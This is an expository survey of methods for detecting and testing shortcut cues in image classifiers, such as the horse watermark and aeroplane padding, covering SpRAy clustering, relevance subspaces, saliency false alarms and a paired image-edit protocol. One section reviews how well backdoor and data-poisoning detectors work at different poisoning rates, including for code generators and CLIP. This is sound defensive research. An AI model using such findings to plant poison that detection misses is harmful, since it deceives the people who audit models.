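If all images get the same number, the sum is zero. If the graph consists of two parts with no links between them, the sum is also zero when all images in the first part get one number and all images in the second part get a different one. If a few links join the two parts, only those links contribute with this assignment, so the sum is small. But in a single well-connected group, any assignment with varied numbers makes many links contribute.

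Each eigenvalue is the smallest value this sum can take under certain constraints on the numbers. The first is always zero and belongs to the assignment with equal numbers. For the second, the numbers must add up to zero and their squares must add up to one. For each later eigenvalue, the numbers must also be uncorrelated with the earlier assignments. The number of zeros equals the number of completely separate groups, and values near zero indicate groups that are almost separate. Eigenvalues of 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.36 would suggest four groups.

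The assignments give images in the same group nearly the same numbers, so a standard clustering method can sort the images into groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of the calculation that adjusts for the number of links per image, which let them compare classes of different sizes.

### Four strategies for horses

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps jumped after the third and fourth values. The four groups were images where the classifier relied on the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the watermark in portrait photographs, and the watermark in landscape photographs. The watermark probably forms two groups because step 2 squeezes both formats into the same square grid, which changes the mark's proportions.

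The researchers also applied the method to the photographs themselves and to the deep network's heatmaps. In both cases the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The watermark covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps.

The eigenvalues can also suggest which classes to inspect first. The researchers ranked the twenty classes by their second eigenvalue for the Fisher vector classifier. Horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before cars in third. The boat heatmaps had one or two loosely connected groups with relevance on the water.

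These results are evidence against a general claim that explanation methods miss rare cues. At a prevalence of 20% and in a fixed place, the watermark is easy to find by grouping, even though it is split between two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the watermark, but the method did not use that knowledge. However, an auditor who looked at 14 random heatmaps would also have a 95% chance of seeing a watermarked horse. At this prevalence, grouping mainly helps by showing the auditor many heatmaps with the same bright corner side by side, which makes the corner harder to dismiss as noise.

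*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses SpRAy on brain scans and adds a useful step, averaging the heatmaps within each group. If every image in a group has the cue, the group's average shows it at full strength, whereas a class-wide average dilutes a rare cue.

### The padding around aeroplanes

SpRAy also found the deep network's padding shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by hand. For "aeroplane", several of the smallest eigenvalues had unusually large gaps between them, and in one small group of heatmaps the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders of the picture.

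To test whether this padding of repeated border pixels mattered, the researchers instead made the test images square by mirroring them at the edges, cropping them, or padding them with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score on aeroplane images. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour.

They then repeated the test on all the images without aeroplanes, a much broader test than the handful of watermark edits. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score, and padding with a suitable plain colour raised it. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, which have padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait ones, which have it at the sides. Most of the network's relevance for aeroplanes was still on the aeroplanes themselves, so it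 did not depend mainly on the padding.

This is the best evidence that grouping can reveal something experts overlook, but it is of little use for judging rarity. About four fifths of the images without aeroplanes have padding at the top and bottom, and the researchers do not report how many aeroplane images were in the group.

### The smallest group that can separate

The number of neighbours in step 3 sets a lower limit on the size of a group. If $m$ images carry the cue, each of them has at most $m-1$ neighbours with the cue. When $m$ is no larger than $k$, the remaining $k-m+1$ links must go to images without it. The share of the group's links that lead outside is then at least

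$$1 - \frac{m-1}{k}.$$

With four watermarked horses and $k = 6$, at least half of the links lead to unmarked horses, so the four images cannot produce an eigenvalue near zero by themselves. A completely separate group needs at least $k+1$ images. Because $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the class size, this is a much smaller share of a large class:

| Images in the class | Neighbours $k$ | Smallest separate group | Share of the class | Random draws for a 95% chance |
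|---|---|---|---|---|
| 274 | 6 | 7 | 2.6% | 116 |
| 1,300 | 8 | 9 | 0.7% | 432 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 11 | 0.1% | 2,722 |

The last column gives the number of random heatmaps an auditor would need to inspect to find a cue at this prevalence. Grouping could therefore save the most work in large classes.

These best-case figures hold only if every marked heatmap is more similar to the other marked ones than to any unmarked one, and no unmarked heatmap has a marked one among its nearest neighbours. A cue that splits into two groups, like the horse watermark, needs twice as many images.

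Reducing $k$ lowers the limit but also breaks up legitimate groups. *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč and colleagues, 2019), the first version of *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, applied SpRAy to ImageNet classes of about 1,300 images. It used ten neighbours instead of eight because smaller values fragmented the graph too much. With ten neighbours, a separate group needs at least 11 images, or 0.8% of the class.

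Nobody seems to have measured how rare a cue SpRAy can find by varying the cue's prevalence within the same class. The controlled tests use common cues. In the demonstration in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits are red. The cues that Anders and colleagues discovered in ImageNet were not rare in their classes either. In the class "stole" (a kind of shawl), they found a group of pictures with rounded corners and another with the same wooden mannequin head. For later tests, they used 10 validation images with the corners and 13 with the head, out of 50 in the class.

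### Cues that move or overlap the object

Euclidean distance compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works badly for a cue whose position varies between images. Suppose a mark adds relevance $\Delta$ to one cell and the heatmaps are otherwise identical. The squared distance is zero between two heatmaps with the mark in the same cell, $\Delta^2$ between a marked and an unmarked heatmap, and $2\Delta^2$ between two heatmaps with the mark in different cells. Heatmaps with the mark in different cells are therefore further from each other than from the unmarked heatmaps, so SpRAy would tend not to link them.

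Shrinking the heatmaps helps when a mark's position varies by a few pixels. On a photograph 480 pixels wide, each cell is 24 pixels wide, so the mark usually stays in the same cell. Shrinking does not help if the mark can be in any corner.

Anders and colleagues also tried the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares heatmaps by the distances between the relevant points within each one. Moving, rotating or mirroring a pattern doesn't change these distances, so two copies of a mark in different corners can still match. With this measure, they found a group of owl pictures with relevance on the face and a group of snake pictures with relevance on the head and coloured neck. However, most groups were much harder to interpret than those based on Euclidean distance, so they went back to Euclidean distance for the rest of the study. They used it to find the rounded corners, watermarks and borders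 in ImageNet, so those findings don't show that the Gromov-Wasserstein distance works for cues that change position.

A cue can also occupy the same pixels as the core feature. In the coloured-digit experiments, 20% of one digit's images showed the digit itself in a distinctive colour. Anders and colleagues kept the relevance of the red, green and blue values separate, because adding them up would have discarded most of the information about colour. The coloured images then separated clearly from the white ones for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9, but not for 2 and 4, where the network had barely learned the colour.

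SpRAy gave no sign of a separate group for the digit 8, even though the network often labelled other coloured digits as eights. For the digit 1, the groups were clearly separate, but the colour caused comparatively few errors. SpRAy can therefore miss a shortcut even at a prevalence of 20%, and how clearly a group separates is a poor measure of how much the cue affects the output.

### Ranking a thousand classes

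Inspecting the eigenvalues of each class by hand is practical for twenty classes but tedious for the thousand in ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore calculated a separability score for each class. They divided its images into clusters, using every number of clusters from 2 to 30, and compared the scatter between clusters with the scatter within them. Their formula gives every cluster equal weight in the scatter between clusters, regardless of its size. This helps find rare cues, because a small cluster far from the others can raise the score as much as a large one.

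"Laptop" had the highest score, 4.77, followed by "stethoscope" with 1.28. The lowest score was 0.41, for "sliding door". The laptop class contains many computer-generated pictures of the same laptop from the same angle, and the stethoscope class contains pictures with strips of padding that were in the original files.

To check the ranking, the researchers examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and noted which seemed to have a spurious cue. The score predicted spurious cues well within the top 20, but little better than chance in the other two sets. Some of the 20 lowest-scoring classes also had spurious cues, so an auditor can use the ranking to decide where to start but not which classes to skip.

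When a class has many strategies, an auditor who looks only at the most distinct cluster can also miss a spurious one. For "swimming trunks", the researchers grouped explanations based on the network's intermediate layers instead of on pixels and divided the class into 32 clusters. The two clusters that contributed most to the separability score contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained pictures of men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not identify them.

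### Separating strategies inside the network

SpRAy assigns each image to one group, even if the model used both the horse and the watermark on that image. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* instead splits each explanation into several parts. The method takes the activations $a$ at one of the network's intermediate layers and a vector $c$, which describes how the output responds to them. It then looks for sets of directions $U_1, \dots, U_K$, all at right angles to each other, that capture distinct patterns with high relevance. The relevance of part $k$ is

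$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c).$$

The directions together cover the whole layer, so the parts add up to the total relevance. Each part has its own heatmap. One part can show the watermark and another the horse, even if they overlap in the picture.

The researchers tested the method on ImageNet's cartons with $K = 4$. One of the four parts highlighted the Chinese watermark. They ranked 100 further training images by the relevance of this part, which separated cartons with the watermark from those without it with an AUC of 0.909. The best cluster from a version of SpRAy reached 0.842. This version used a simpler clustering method than the original, and with 100 images each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the difference is only moderate evidence that the new method is better. They expect a larger advantage for cues whose position varies between images, but the watermark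 in this test was mostly in the same place.

The cue was also very common, appearing on 42 of the 100 cartons. The same AUC would be much less useful for a rare cue. If the scores of marked and unmarked images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the unmarked images flags about 60% of the marked ones at this AUC. About 90% of the flagged images then have the mark if 42% of all the images have it, compared with about 15% if only 1.5% have it. That 15% would still be ten times the share in the whole class, but it assumes that one of the four parts would still be devoted to a cue on so few images.

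#### Components of a class score

The method that Neuhaus and colleagues used to find the bird feeder is better suited to rare cues. The last layer of their network multiplies 2,048 features by the weights for a class and sums the products to get the class score. They recorded these products for every training image of the class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. Each component accounts for part of the class score.

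They kept the 128 components with the largest variance. For each one, they started from a plain grey picture and changed it to increase the component as much as possible. They then selected the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. For each of these ten, a person looked at the picture, the five training images on which the component was strongest, and the heatmaps for those images. For "hummingbird", one of the pictures showed a bird feeder without a bird.

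This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all of ImageNet, compared with roughly 1,200 hours for inspecting 199 random explanations per class. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

A cue's frequency affects the first selection but not the second. If a cue adds $\Delta$ to a component on a share $p$ of the images, it causes a variance of $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. This is about eleven times smaller at $p = 0.015$ than at $p = 0.2$, so a rare cue's component ranks lower and may not be among the first 128. The second selection uses the grey picture, which depends on how strongly the network responds to the component. In the final check, all five examples must show the cue, so at least five training images must contain it. That is 0.4% of an ImageNet class, although nobody has tested whether the method finds cues this rare.

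An earlier project, Salient ImageNet, selected the five individual features with the highest average contribution to each class, but it did not find the feeder. Averaging tends to select features common to most images of a class, and several of the top features for hummingbirds responded to similar pictures.

The approach of Neuhaus and colleagues needs a network trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to its input, because the grey pictures from an ordinary network turn into meaningless noise. The network they used was only 57.4% accurate. Other ImageNet models shared many of its spurious features, but the approach would miss a cue that only the auditor's own model has learned.

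### Sparse autoencoders and other recent methods

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. It is therefore normal for a feature to be active on very few images. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses this technique to audit a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. For each feature, an AI model receives the five training X-rays on which the feature is most active, with the relevant areas highlighted, and rates the feature from 0 (clearly evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious, such as a medical device or the edge of the image).

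Using an AI model removes most of the human work of inspection, so an auditor can check every feature instead of a selection. As with the bird feeder, five examples are enough in principle. But a sparse autoencoder has a limited number of features and learns those that most reduce its average error, so it may not learn a separate feature for a very rare cue.

Other methods don't need to group images within a class. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for features shared by images of different classes that the model assigns to the same class. This works well for cues like the water jets that make fountains look like fireboats. But when a cue appears almost only in one class, as the horse watermark does, an ordinary dataset contains almost no misclassified images for the method to learn from. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text, searches the data for attributes that occur with a label more or less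 often than expected, then tests which of them the model relies on. Its definition of such an attribute has no minimum frequency, but with few examples it is hard to distinguish a real association from chance.

### Experiments that vary the frequency

Researchers who study backdoors do vary how often a cue occurs. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) compares several detection methods on CIFAR-10, with planted patterns on 1% to 10% of the training images. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for structure across many images, gave results that depended heavily on this frequency. The paper's own method, which looks within each image for a small pattern that is enough to produce the model's output, gave much more stable results. Even a pattern on 1% of the training images is not very rare within a class. If an attacker adds a pattern to 500 of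 the 50,000 images and relabels them all as aeroplanes, those images make up about 9% of the aeroplane class.

Spectral signatures somewhat resemble the components of Neuhaus and colleagues. The method finds the directions in which internal activations vary most and flags the images furthest along them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that the best number of directions is higher when planted examples are rarer. The variance formula predicts this, because a rarer cue ranks lower among the directions. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also found that detection suffers when planted examples are scarce. Without an obvious trigger, detection was poor even when 20% of the examples were planted.

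Rarity can also make detection easier. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) looks for images that are isolated from their $k$ nearest neighbours. This works when few images are planted. If there are many, each has similar neighbours and no longer looks isolated, so $k$ has to be larger. With one isolation measure, the AUC was 0.0 when 10% of the images were planted, meaning that every planted image was rated less isolated than every clean one. SpRAy, by contrast, needs more than $k$ similar images to form a separate group. An auditor could therefore look at the most isolated heatmaps as well as the groups.

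However, results for backdoors may not carry over to accidental cues. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to CIFAR-10 images in two ways. In the first, they put it on 25% of the aeroplane images. In the second, they put it on 10% of all images and relabelled those as aeroplanes. Spectral signatures identified the marked images perfectly (AUC 1.0) when they had been relabelled, but hardly better than chance when they had not.

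They attribute the difference to the patch being the only evidence for "aeroplane" on a relabelled picture of a dog, whereas a real aeroplane gives the network other evidence. This is plausible, but if they chose the relabelled images at random, the patch was also on about 53% of the images labelled "aeroplane" in the second case, twice the share in the first. They also do not report whether the first network had learned to use the patch at all.

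## Testing whether the model uses a suspected cue

After noticing a watermark in one or more heatmaps, an auditor needs to find out whether it affects the model's output. Heatmaps alone aren't enough to tell, because they can miss a cue that the model uses or highlight one that it ignores. Researchers have produced both errors in experiments with planted cues. Editing the cue and comparing the outputs is a more direct test.

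### Explanations of models with planted cues

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three artefacts to the training images of one class: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the artefact, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class trained with the artefact. This test is stricter than Yang and colleagues' spurious score because the predicted label has to change. They classed a network as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three artefacts.

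They then tested three types of explanation. They used four feature attribution methods, which produce heatmaps. Concept activation measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the result for a given test image.

The table shows how closely the heatmaps of tagged images resembled an ideal picture that highlights only the tag, with ranges covering the four methods. The similarity measure gives 1 for identical pictures, and the paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

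| Task | Networks that use the tag | Networks that ignore the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The right-hand column measures false alarms. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for networks that use the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignore it, so its evidence of tag use was slightly stronger for the networks that ignore the tag. With the blurred background, the heatmaps missed a cue that the networks relied on. Their similarity to the ideal picture was only 0.13 to 0.35, even though every image had the blur.

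An auditor who doesn't know the cue may see only images without it. On such images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of networks that use the cue with those of normal networks, and concluded that the difference would not alert anyone. That is probably right, but their numbers don't clearly support it. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale. Two normal networks trained from different random weights would also give somewhat different heatmaps, but the published tables don't include that comparison.

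Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised no false alarms, and its scores for other concepts did not reveal any of the artefacts. Training-point ranking listed more images with the artefact when the test image also had it, but an auditor would have to know to pick such a test image.

In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 to 5. Among those who did not know about possible artefacts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. Explanations therefore made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among participants who knew about possible artefacts, only concept activation explanations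 lowered the median to 2.

Adebayo and colleagues did not vary how often the cue appears in training. In their bone age example, the tag is on every image of the target class. Their results therefore concern cues the auditor doesn't know about, and only indirectly rare ones. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the frequency of a patch in training, using three classes from CIFAR-10. When the patch was more common, more of the most salient pixels fell inside it. All the test images in this measurement had the patch, so a rare cue may be harder to recognise on a heatmap even when it is present, as well as harder to find.

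#### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In an artificial example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for detecting a known cue, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. They propose training a second classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the network being explained relies on a cue. An accuracy of 50% means the explanations contain no usable information.

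For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that don't, on images of simple computer-generated shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30 of each. When the explanations were heatmaps, it correctly judged whether a network relied on the artefact 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes and 99% to 100% for three-dimensional ones. For the three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time even on images of other classes without the artefact, where a person sees nothing unusual in the heatmap.

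This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces in explanations of clean images. It doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown cue, because the second classifier learned from 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on that artefact. Anyone who can train such networks already suspects the cue and can test it more simply by editing images.

People can sometimes see signs of a learned shortcut in heatmaps of images that lack the cue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network with a planted shortcut, which was right on 98% of images with a marker and 63% of images without it. On 92% of the images without the marker, Grad-CAM, a heatmap method based on a network's later layers, peaked where the marker would have been. A simpler method did so on 56%.

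The absence of a cue can also be evidence, but it is weak evidence when the cue is rare. If a share $p$ of the horse images carry a corner mark that no other class has, the mark's absence multiplies the odds of "horse" by $1-p$. The odds fall by a factor of 50 at $p = 0.98$, by a fifth at $p = 0.2$, and by only 1.5% at $p = 0.015$, so using the absence of such a rare mark would barely change the model's predictions.

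### Watermarks that stand out whether or not a model uses them

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined false alarms with the horse watermark in mind. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a light, translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and the third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

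They measured performance by the AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC in the earlier experiments. Here it is the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. The results, multiplied by 100, were:

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
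| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded images used the watermark as a shortcut, since their score fell by 13 points when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The networks trained on balanced images scored about the same on all three test sets.

If heatmaps revealed what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the heatmaps of the confounded networks than in those of the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, two of them variants of LRP. They made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and calculated

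$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance per pixel in the watermark}}{\text{average importance per pixel in the whole image}},$$

where importance is the absolute value of the heatmap score. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels get twice the average importance. On images with the watermark, the means over cats and dogs were:

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
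| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

On the same images without the watermark, the means were between 1.0 and 1.2. The watermark stood out most for networks that had never seen one in training. A simple edge filter, which involves no trained model, gave 1.7. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

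Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in RIW. Whether the watermark was associated with a class in training (confounded networks) or not (balanced networks) explained only 2% to 3%.

The last figure somewhat understates the effect of training, because it includes the test images without a watermark, where the networks differ little. On the watermarked images alone, the published means and standard errors imply about 15% for LRP-ε and 19% for LRP-αβ. An auditor who knew the typical values for both kinds of network could correctly identify which kind a network was from one LRP-ε heatmap about two times in three. In practice, the auditor has one model and no such values. An RIW of 1.9 could come from a network that uses the watermark as a shortcut, one that has learned to ignore it, or one trained on images without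 it.

#### When a highlighted watermark is not a false alarm

Not every highlighted watermark in this experiment is an error. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean images but 84.7 on the confounded test set, so the watermark affected their outputs even though they could not have learned to link it with dogs. A network trained on balanced images may also need to detect the watermark to discount it where it covers part of an animal. Clark and colleagues call a feature with this role a suppressor and warn that "correcting" a network that uses one could make it worse.

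Part of the effect comes from how a program stores pictures. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with dark pixels stored as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones. The pictures and the networks' performance stayed practically the same, but LRP-ε gave the watermark less importance than the same area without the watermark. Under this rule, a pixel's contribution is its value times a weight, so a pixel stored as zero gets no relevance however much it matters. LRP-αβ, which handles positive and negative contributions separately, still highlighted the watermark.

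They also repeated the study with brightness instead of a watermark, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness was correlated with a class in the training data.

The biggest limitation of RIW is that it uses absolute values, so a watermark that always counts towards "dog" can have the same RIW as one whose pixels count partly for and partly against it. The signs may distinguish a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* shows signed LRP heatmaps for a network that had learned to associate a bold watermark with smiling faces. That watermark had positive relevance for "smiling" and negative relevance for "not smiling", a difference that absolute values would remove. Clark and colleagues did not test whether signed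 heatmaps separate the confounded networks from the balanced ones.

Grouping heatmaps doesn't solve the problem either, because a clustering method such as SpRAy could put the watermarked images in their own group even if the model ignores the watermark. In all three kinds of network, the watermark was clearly visible in the pattern that accounted for most of the variation between heatmaps of watermarked images, and RIW differed sharply between images with and without the watermark.

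### What this means for the horse watermark

Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine successful uses of heatmaps, including the horse case. They describe the evidence in that case as a heatmap that highlighted a watermark, plus the discovery that the watermark goes with one class. Their objection would be serious if there were no other evidence. The watermark is sharp-edged lettering, and the Fisher vector classifier uses descriptions of edges, so its heatmap might have been bright there anyway.

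Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the images. The classifier missed a horse after they removed the watermark, and it detected a horse in a picture of a car after they added the watermark. These results concern the classifier's output, so they don't depend on the heatmap. The bright corner also vanished from the heatmap after the removal, but this is much weaker evidence, because a method that simply highlights lettering would show the same change.

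The deep network is a partial counterexample to the salience explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues analyzed it with LRP-αβ, using the same settings as Clark and colleagues ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$). The network was probably never trained on images with the horse watermark, though this is unconfirmed. If it wasn't, it resembles the networks trained without watermarks, for which this method gave the mark three times the average importance. Yet the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, and SpRAy found no separate group for the watermark.

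Salience therefore doesn't always dominate. But the networks differed in size and training, and the logo and text in the cat and dog pictures took up 12% of the pixels, which is large for a watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues also looked at signed heatmaps, on which a mixture of weak positive and negative relevance would be less noticeable. They used a different LRP rule for the Fisher vector classifier than for the deep network, which confounds the comparison between their two heatmaps. Clark and colleagues write that they used the settings that had highlighted the watermark, but their αβ settings match the ones Lapuschkin and colleagues used for the deep network, whose heatmap did not highlight it.

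The published descriptions of the edits mention no control patch, so any lettering in the corner might have made the model label the car a "horse". The removal makes this less likely, but a few more edits would have ruled it out.

### The paired edit test

A full test changes the cue in both directions and repeats each change with a control:

1. Copy the mark from several training images, and note its usual size, position and opacity.
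2. Add it to images of other classes.
3. Remove it from images of the target class that have it.
4. Make control edits. For the insertions, add a different mark of equal size and contrast in the same place. For the removals, erase an equally large area elsewhere in the same image.
5. Record the model's scores for all versions of each image, and compare them image by image.

For an insertion, let $s$ be the model's score for the target class. The response specific to the cue on image $i$ is

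$$d_i = s(x_i^{\text{cue}}) - s(x_i^{\text{control}}).$$

The unedited image's score cancels out of this difference, but the auditor still needs it to see whether the control alone changes the score.

| Effect of the cue | Effect of the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Target score rises | None | The model uses the cue |
| Target score rises | Target score rises as much | The model reacts to any mark in that place |
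| Errors spread over many classes | The same | The marks distract the model or cover the object |
| None | None | Any reliance is too weak to detect on these images |

Several studies use parts of this procedure. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) marked chest X-rays with a different symbol for each diagnosis, then tested the models on X-rays that had a symbol but not the matching diagnosis. To test suspected patterns in ImageNet, *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) took examples of each pattern from search engines and blended them into images of other classes, at places the researchers had marked by hand.

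In their watermark experiment, Bykov and colleagues kept length and font size the same across scripts, so the stronger response to Chinese characters is unlikely to be a response to small text in general. The control is imperfect because Chinese characters have more strokes and therefore more edges. For a copyright line, a better control might be other words in the same font.

Comparing each image with and without the mark matters because images differ so much. Suppose scores vary between images with a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the mark raises every score by $0.2\tau$. An AUC that compares all marked images with all unmarked ones, as Bykov and colleagues did, would be only 0.56, while the paired comparison would show every score going up.

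Scores are also more informative than labels, because a cue can have a large effect without changing the top answer. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) added four purple dots to synthetic pictures of skin, because dermatologists' pen marks may be associated with more serious lesions. It measured how much the log-probability of "malignant" changed on average, separately for lighter and darker skin.

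#### How many images to edit

A rare cue is hard to find, but its rarity doesn't limit the number of images available for this test, because the auditor can insert the cue into any image that lacks it. For example, the auditor could paste the watermark into all of the roughly 4,700 PASCAL VOC 2007 test images without horses.

If the model's label stays the same for all $n$ edited images, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the edit changes the label for less than about $3/n$ of such images. With 30 images, the auditor can rule out a rate above 10%, and with 300, a rate above 1%. Whether 1% matters depends on how common the mark will be in the images people give the model.

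To show that the cue has more effect than the control, the auditor counts the images on which only one of them changes the label. If the two were equally effective, each would be equally likely to be the one that changes the label on such an image. With six such images, the probability that the same one changes the label every time would be $2 \times 0.5^6$, or 3%. If the cue changes the label on 10% of images and the control on none, testing about 90 images gives a 90% chance of finding at least six that the cue changes. Comparing scores often requires fewer images. If the average $d_i$ is half the standard deviation of the $d_i$ values, about 35 images give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

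Removal tests are harder for a rare cue because they need images that already have it. PASCAL VOC has about 55 test images of horses with the watermark. If it had only four, the result would not pass the same coin-toss test even if the classifier missed all four horses after the removal, because four tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time. The auditor can also use training images, but the network may have memorised them and recognise them without the cue. Another option is to add the watermark to horse images that lack it, preferably ones that the model only just misses.

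Pasting the same mark into a thousand images tests only that one mark. Li and colleagues found that a different wording can have a much weaker effect, so an auditor should use several real examples of the mark and report the results for each. The results also apply only to the model under test. For example, *SwordBench* reports that its written class names did not lower the accuracy of DINOv2, one of the image models it tested.

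#### How edits can mislead

Erasing part of an image adds a new visual feature. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that nobody can simply remove pixels from an image, and that blacking them out can bias the test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one of their examples, in which a network labels a picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" after the researchers black out random squares. A vision transformer was less affected. If an auditor covers a watermark with a black box and the classifier then misses the horse, the classifier may be reacting to the box rather than to the loss of the watermark.

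Filling the erased area with plausible background is usually better than covering it with a plain box, although a poor fill can leave visible edges or blur. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) does both, either replacing an object's bounding box with grey or filling in only the object's own pixels. It also avoids covering the main object, because missing a horse that is no longer visible should not count as a failure to recognise horses. If erasing a similar patch of grass elsewhere lowers the horse score just as much as removing the watermark, the drop after removing the watermark is not evidence of a shortcut.

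Inserting a cue can also give misleading results. The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for each area of the image, so it may not respond to a watermark in the wrong corner. If preprocessing crops the edges, the model may never receive the mark. A pasted mark can also be too faint, or its sharp outline can cause a response that the original mark would not. Viewing the image as the model receives it, after scaling and cropping, catches many of these mistakes.

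Removing a cue can also have no effect even when the model uses it. A picture of a watermarked horse beside a hurdle gives the Fisher vector classifier two shortcuts, and the hurdle alone may keep the score above the threshold after the watermark is removed. Adding the watermark to pictures without horses or hurdles avoids this overlap. But if the watermark changes the label only in pictures that already score fairly close to the threshold for "horse", a street scene may keep its label, so the test should also include meadows, fences and other animals.

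## Reducing reliance on a cue, known or unknown

After a paired edit test confirms that a classifier uses a watermark, developers can change the training images, the training procedure or the trained network. Most of these repairs require knowing which images carry the watermark. Because rare cues often go unnoticed, researchers have also looked for ways to weaken unidentified cues.

### Removing a known cue from the data

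The simplest repair is to delete every image that carries the cue and retrain from scratch. For the horse detector, this would remove about 57 of the 287 horse images used for training. Anders and colleagues point out that such images also contain useful features, so deleting them may be especially harmful when there is little training data. Cropping or painting over the mark keeps the horses, but if the repair is visible and appears only in horse images, it would be a new cue.

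The clean-up also has to be thorough. In the least-squares example with $S = 1{,}000$, the watermark has 92% of its possible effect. If the developers miss one marked image in ten, about six remain, and the effect is still 54%. Missing hard images does the most harm, because the model learns the cue most strongly from them.

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) argues for cleaning the data instead of the model, because doing so permanently keeps the shortcut from returning when someone trains a new model on the same data. This holds for shortcuts that come from the cleaned dataset, but a model that starts from pretrained weights may already have learned the cue elsewhere.

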